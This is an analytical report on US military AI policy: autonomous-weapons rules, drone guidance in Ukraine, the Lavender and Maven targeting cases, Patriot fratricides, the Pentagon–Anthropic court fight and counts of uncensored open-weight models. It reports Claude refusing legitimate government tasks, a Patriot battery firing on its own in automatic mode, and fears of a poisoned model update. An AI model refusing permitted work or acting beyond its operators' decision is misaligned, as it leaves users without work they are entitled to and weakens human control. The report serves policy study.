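The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, wrote that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. It also reported that some senior military and defence leaders thought the country might be compelled to develop them if its competitors did.

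### The update that Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. It contrasts this with competitors who use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

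The memorandum is an official statement of the view that constraints are a competitive weakness, but it gives no evidence about any particular delay and names no safeguard to remove. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It is also meant to stop suppliers from disabling or restricting AI that the military depends on.

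A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, defended the constraint on competitive grounds in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that such incidents could lead allied countries to withdraw US basing or overflight rights. An enemy might even cause such an incident on purpose by manipulating a weapon that the military had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger, but cited no assessment of his own.

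A Pentagon official responded to such worries in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June. The official said the directive holds that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such requirement, though the statement may be true of current practice.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about another revision because he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons. His argument is plausible for failures that hurt the military's own side, but less reassuring for failures that hurt only foreign civilians, which a commander has less reason to notice. Horowitz also thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

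The Senate's defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks and turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS, but the bill doesn't spell out what that judgment involves. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved the rules. A law would make the constraint harder to drop, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

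In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for clarifying the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The 90 days ran out on September 3. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the double senior review as current policy in *Winning by the Rules*. No updated text seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it.

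Wood and Hamilton give the best available explanation of why the review might really slow a military down. A target-recognition model works better if engineers retrain it on recent battlefield data. But small changes in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so each version needs testing, which can take longer than building the next version. If the review starts only when a weapon is ready to deploy, the approved version is already out of date, and fixing any defect means reworking everything built on it.

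They propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies during development, rather than cutting the Pentagon's review. Reviewers would then have most of their evidence before development ends, which could shorten the delay without weakening the review. However, companies could decide how much advice to take, and a careless company would probably take the least.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

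On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and other robotic weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The command is to both buy and use the weapons, so that operators and companies can make changes quickly. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up.

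By December the command existed mainly as a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 that DefenseScoop obtained. The memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending Trump the choice of a first permanent commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee included permission for a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" in its defence bill. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act in time.

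The leaked memo is good evidence of the Pentagon's schedule, but not of whether the Pentagon will keep to it. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", with nothing about human judgment. The command is still subject to Directive 3000.09, which applies to every part of the department. But the command will have strong reasons to find the senior review slow, and the officials who run the review will have to say no to a four-star commander. In the nuclear case, the engineers who pressed for safety worked for a separate laboratory with its own budget, and the new command has no obvious equivalent.

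### Negotiations at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026 with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. The previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The new wording suggests a move from listing elements to drafting the instrument, but it doesn't commit anyone to negotiate a treaty.

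A single country can block a decision in the CCW, which works by consensus, but the UN General Assembly can pass non-binding resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it. When a similar text came before an Assembly committee in November 2025, the vote was 156 to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

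Russia argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. It also says that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than people, who get tired and frightened. The United States has long made a similar argument about accuracy. It has opposed a new treaty and preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023.

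China has expressed support for banning autonomous weapons, but only a very narrow set of them. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates with no human involvement throughout its mission, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all of those features. A ban limited to such weapons would require China to give up almost nothing, and it would not cover most of the drones that armies are developing.

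Ukraine abstained in the 2024 vote. It would probably give up more than most countries by accepting a strict rule, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and loses many of its drones to jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

The states that want a treaty include Austria, which has led the Assembly resolutions, and Brazil. They argue that a machine can't weigh a human life against a military advantage, and that nobody would clearly be responsible for its mistakes. Many favour an approach close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in 2021 recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the rest.

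### Would a ban bind only those who obey it?

Opponents of a treaty often argue that honest states would give up a useful weapon while dishonest ones kept it. The race models partly support this argument, because in many of them restraint makes sense only if a side trusts its rival to show restraint too. That trust is hard to build with autonomous weapons, because the same drone may or may not wait for an operator's approval depending on its software, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at the airframe.

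How much a state loses by obeying a weapons treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. Under the Red Cross proposal, it could still use automatic defences against missiles and drones, and guidance software that follows a target chosen by a pilot. It could not send out machines that choose people to kill, while a rival that broke the treaty could. It is uncertain whether that advantage would decide a war. The rival would also risk its weapons attacking its own troops, and the treaty could make it harder to buy parts or sell the weapons abroad.

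The reply is most convincing for weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, because few militaries depend on those today. It is less convincing for weapons that search for vehicles on their own where radios don't work. These have clearer military value and may endanger civilians less, so a state that followed the rules would give up more for less benefit.

The Pentagon official told NOTUS that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. If so, a treaty requiring this would not change what the United States does now. The US objection to such a treaty must then be about keeping open the option of taking people out of those decisions, which is how the leaders cited by the Congressional Research Service put it.

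### Jamming and drone guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence that a link to a human operator can be a handicap. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera. Jammers can drown out the radio signal, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends towards its target. Either can make the drone miss in the last few hundred metres.

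Terminal guidance software controls the last part of a drone's flight, even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then tracks its image and steers the drone into the target. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the share of drones that hit their targets at 10 to 20 percent under manual control and around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation.

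At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it, so the software would save money even if it tripled the price of a drone. It would also save time for pilots, who are harder to replace than drones.

These figures come from people involved in the war and the industry around it, not from a controlled trial. Developers have a product to sell, and units may try new equipment on easier targets or give it to their best pilots. Other estimates of the hit rate without the software are higher. Reuters reported in July 2024 that most Ukrainian units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, though the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. The 80 percent it gave for AI-guided drones was a prediction. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote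 in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 30 percent of drones hit without the software and 75 percent with it, the software multiplies the hit rate by two and a half instead of five. That is still a large advantage, but its size depends heavily on which pilots and which part of the front someone measures.

Most of this gain is possible with a human still choosing the target. A drone that follows a tank picked by its pilot is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and even the lost-link rule of 2012 would have allowed it. The hit rates are therefore weak evidence for drones that choose their own targets. Such drones would have an extra advantage only where jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, or where one person has to manage many drones at once.

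Ukraine and Russia have also found a way around jamming that keeps the pilot in control. Some drones unroll a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands without a radio signal. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. But both armies have used these drones widely, which suggests that they wanted a reliable connection more than they wanted to remove the pilot. Cable doesn't help much with long flights or large swarms, so the pressure for more autonomy is likely to be strongest there.

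### Lavender and the 20-second check

A person can approve every strike and still have little control. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army approved broad use of Lavender's lists after a check of a few hundred names showed that the system was right about 90 percent of the time.

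One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and described the human role as a "stamp of approval". A 10 percent error rate across the whole list of 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were listed by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military's rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

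The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database that combines intelligence could also produce a score, and an army can have a rule that its officers ignore. The officers' testimony is anonymous and outsiders can't check it, but several people described the practice from experience. The denial is on the record and comes from an institution that could face legal consequences. Neither side has published logs of how long analysts spent on each name.

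If the officers' account is right, careful checking would have been feasible, though slower. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The longer checks would take 26 analysts working eight-hour shifts roughly a month. Ten minutes may be too little to verify intelligence about a person's identity, and an army at war has other work for its analysts. Still, a large military could spare 26 analysts for a month, so the short checks look more like a choice about priorities than an unavoidable result of competition.

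### Maven and the school in Minab

Similar questions arose about the United States in 2026. Maven, an AI system built by the software company Palantir, helps the military find and choose targets. After the US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that one strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

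NOTUS describes the strike as a US mistake and reports that outdated data had apparently labelled the school as a military facility. *Newsweek* cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Those reports depend on officials who may have wanted to shift the blame to another office or to the software. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

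Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, but it has an interest in saying so, and the findings are secret. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether Maven suggested the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike had seen.

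The number of strikes doesn't prove that people rushed the decisions. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven people working in parallel around the clock could spend ten minutes on each. They couldn't discover in ten minutes that a building had changed its use years ago, unless someone had updated the file. If old data caused the error, a person checking the same data would have repeated it.

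Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised the more general concern that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI identifies the targets and shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were giving opinions, not the results of an investigation, but their concern fits the Lavender testimony and the reports about Minab.

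Directive 3000.09 does little about software that only recommends targets. Such software isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person still selects the targets. The directive lists pointing out and ranking possible targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, and it doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. That would move testing closer to where the mistakes happen. It would also subject a much larger and faster-changing body of software to review, where Wood and Hamilton expect the worst delays.

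### When autonomy shot down its own side

Autonomy can also weaken a military. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board. The case for relying on a machine is strongest for weapons like the Patriot, whose crews may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

In March a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. In April another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the second case in *Army of None* (2018). The crew had been ordered to ready the launchers but had not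 decided to fire. The system fired by itself because it was in automatic mode.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its investigation in 2005. The Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But their operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries saw far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,000 sorties but two of the eleven targets they engaged.

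The evidence here is better than for Lavender or Minab because two governments investigated their own failures and published findings that embarrassed them. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, but they had a wrong label and very little time, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that a person should always decide. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews need much more training to supervise an automated weapon than the Army had given them. Without it, they tend to accept the machine's output without question.

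The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The later directive would exempt a supervised system of this kind from the senior review when it defends a base against missiles, but the system would still have to meet the testing and training requirements.

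## Court records and contracts: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier's contract terms can also place a safety constraint on a military. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove two use restrictions from its agreements with Anthropic. When the company refused, the Pentagon excluded it from the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made public emails, a risk memorandum and sworn declarations. These documents show more about each side's motives than outsiders usually learn in such disputes, although two courts drew opposite conclusions from them.

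### The "any lawful use" clause

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy based on the idea that "speed wins". He wanted models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under this language, the customer may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy prohibits it.

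Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy left out the department's ethical principles for AI and promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Hegseth also announced that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would offer Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The strategy removed only the supplier's additional restrictions and left the military's own rules on human control in place.

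A supplier's restriction adds most where the law is permissive or older than the technology. A contract doesn't need to prohibit war crimes, because the law already does. But US policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, and US agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial brokers without a warrant.

### How the negotiations failed

The restrictions caused little trouble for two years. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good working relationship. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

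Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

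Michael later gave two reasons for believing that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. The first was a meeting on December 4, where he said its leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin described this as an offer to make exceptions. But the arrangement could have left an officer waiting on the phone during an operation, so Michael's objection was reasonable even if the offer was meant to be flexible.

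His other reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to a software vendor. The evidence for this reason is weaker. The record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide it without the restrictions.

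Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3, citing two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

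### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It published only excerpts of the contract. These allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but prohibit using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and run the safety filters itself.

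OpenAI's published weapons term mostly repeats rules the Pentagon already had. OpenAI argued that the term still adds to them, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later change to the rules wouldn't loosen the term. But those rules don't ban fully autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's term would allow one that had passed the Pentagon's review, while Anthropic's restriction would not.

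In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just won business from his company, and nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can check how the filters work on classified systems. Whether or not they work, the agreement made Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere credible.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

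Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2 was the government's main justification for the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

Anthropic gave evidence that once it supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government offered no evidence in reply. The military version has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it.

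The government then changed its argument, saying that the real danger was a secretly "poisoned" future version of Claude. Its lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out in the order that many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update.

The ban on autonomous weapons was only a promise in a contract, with no technical control to enforce it, and the Pentagon could have broken it without Anthropic's knowledge. Claude's trained refusals, by contrast, stay with the model wherever it is used. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) states that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

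In the example the government cited most often, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The incident shows that safety training can obstruct legitimate government work, but it didn't involve the military version or either of the disputed restrictions. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't have prevented the refusals either, because giving a customer permission to use a model doesn't retrain it.

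NSPM-11, the memorandum on military AI that Trump signed in June 2026, addresses this fear by requiring that no company be able to disable a military AI system. If Lin's account of the technology is right, the military version of Claude already met that requirement. The requirement could have a much greater effect on suppliers that run models on their own servers, because they can block a request as it arrives. OpenAI's description of its filters suggests that it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude, although OpenAI accepted the contract language that Anthropic refused.

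### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The company first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them.

Much of the evidence came from the government's own papers. Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic increased when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Two days after Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with that description.

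Lin also found that the law the government had used in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, didn't apply to Anthropic. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The procedure was also flawed. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. The government's lawyers conceded that no law supported his order banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

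Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin (2026) had already said in her preliminary injunction of March 26 that the Pentagon could lawfully switch to other suppliers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth's second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

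On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference from Lin's ruling:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Judge Lin) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
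| Intended effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" its operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" its operation |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Anthropic argued that the second law also required bad intent, but Katsas disagreed. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which implies a motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes his conclusion that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

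On that reading, Katsas thought the Pentagon had ample grounds. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, some of those restrictions had already blocked government tasks, and the argument over a recent operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Henderson used the same methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a supply chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

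Her objection is strong, because most software licences restrict how customers may use the product. The law does require the head of an agency to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But these conditions do little to limit exclusions if courts accept a bare statement that they have been met, and Lin described Hegseth's findings under the other law as that kind of statement.

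The judges also disagreed about motive, which the wording of the laws can't explain. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The ultimatum supports him, since Hegseth used it to demand a change to the contract. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished.

Lin's reading fits other parts of the record better. The government told her it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which suggests that signing would not have removed the supposed risk. Anthropic's refusal to sign a military contract also doesn't explain why agencies with no role in national security had to stop using Claude. Most plausibly, the refusal led to the break, and anger at Anthropic's public stance made the punishment much broader. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing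 only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so it didn't have to justify the broader measures.

The two courts also differed on whether the Pentagon had to hear Anthropic's side before acting. Lin found no emergency that justified skipping this step. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it respond afterwards.

Under the rulings, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and the order against doing any business with Anthropic.

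On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) supports the petition's legal argument and argues that the congressional record favors a narrower reading of the law than the dictionary definitions suggest.

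The petition was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for that prediction, especially since appeals courts turn down most such petitions.

### Who should decide what a military AI may do

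The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a military budget or change the law, but neither can remove a company's executives. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two restrictions were sensible. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

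The argument is also practical. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander using several AI models would have to remember what each one prohibited, and a supplier might interpret a vague term differently from the Pentagon's lawyers. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. No one has documented such a failure with Claude, but a military has good reason to try to prevent one before it happens.

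Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its main argument, which Amodei made to Michael, was that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the restrictions reflected what the company knew about how its models fail. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms didn't suit it. People don't usually accuse a manufacturer of seeking a veto over a customer's business when it refuses to certify a part for a use it considers unsafe.

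That comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Claude may become reliable enough to choose targets, which would remove Anthropic's technical objection, but the objection to mass surveillance would remain because a more capable model makes surveillance easier. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is partly a political judgment about what the law should forbid, and the government can fairly reply that such judgments belong to Congress. It is also fair for Anthropic to answer that it has no duty to sell its product for mass surveillance until Congress acts.

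Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use. WFMD, a radio station, quotes him as calling mass surveillance of Americans illegal and rejecting autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement". If that was the department's position, the restrictions would have blocked nothing the Pentagon planned to do, and the two sides were arguing about future decisions. Neither would rely on the other's word alone, whether Parnell's statement or Anthropic's assurance that it wouldn't interfere.

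Both sides also relied on the unpredictability of AI. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". They were concerned that Claude might not work when soldiers needed it, the *always* half of the always/never problem. Anthropic was worried about the *never* half, that Claude might attack the wrong people. Removing a use restriction doesn't make the model more predictable, so it doesn't reduce the danger of attacking the wrong people. It reduces the danger of Claude not working only if the restriction itself might have stopped it.

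### The price of refusing a dominant buyer

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only shop elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also damage Anthropic's business with other customers. By refusing, Anthropic therefore risked losing far more than the value of the contract.

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. Anthropic's lawsuit gave it a reason to overstate the loss, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

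The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. By then Lin's injunction had suspended most of the measures, so the growth is weak evidence of what they would have done. It suggests that a quick court order can protect a supplier from much of the harm, at least if the supplier can afford to litigate.

In the race models, a fine for cutting corners makes restraint more attractive, but here the Pentagon imposed something like a fine on restraint. The courts have so far allowed part of it. The Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the D.C. Circuit has also let it bar Anthropic from its contractors' military work. Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from the contractors' other business went beyond any power his own lawyers would defend. But an order like that can do harm before a judge blocks it, because contractors that depend on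 the Pentagon won't want to test its legality. Industry groups told Lin that their members had already ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the penalty. But they cover only customers who use Claude, so the penalty meant they would protect fewer people.

The dispute provides little evidence that the restrictions were a military handicap. The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order, while the phase-out was still under way. If, as reported, the Maven targeting system was still running Claude, a contract that ruled out autonomous killing did not prevent a very fast campaign in which people approved the strikes. That restriction might matter more in a war where jamming cuts the links to human operators.

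It is also hard to tell how other suppliers would respond to similar pressure. Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon's money, but a small defence contractor might not. The personal hostility of early 2026 may also have been unusual. The penalty doesn't explain every loosening of AI companies' rules, since Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier. The suppliers most affected may be the hardest to find, because a company that sees what happened to Anthropic and quietly leaves a restriction out of its next draft contract has no reason to sue, so there is no court record.

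## Measurements of open-weight AI models with safety training removed

When the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's restrictions, it had to negotiate and then find another supplier. A user of an open-weight model doesn't have to do either, because anyone who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) can alter them so that it stops refusing requests. The maker can't see this happen, so researchers have studied the altered models that people share publicly, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest site for distributing open models.

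### How many altered models there are

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (*Future Internet*, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories for models with safety training removed on Hugging Face by September 2025. A repository usually holds one model. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words suggesting that someone had removed a model's safeguards. The search would have missed altered models with neutral descriptions. It also included words such as "roleplay", which can describe a model whose safety training is intact.

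In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately keyword matching identifies such models. It correctly classified about 74 percent of 2,436 models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their word list differed from Sokhansanj's, so this is only a rough guide to the error in the 8,608 figure.

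Lin and colleagues counted uncensored models differently, by tracing which earlier models and datasets each developer had built on. They found 11,598 by July 2025. Their definition includes models that never had safety training, so the figure isn't limited to models that had it removed.

Most of the entries in these counts are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware than the original models. They made up about 75 percent of the models that Lin and colleagues found. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and March 2026. An AI model sorted the originals from the copies, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgment.

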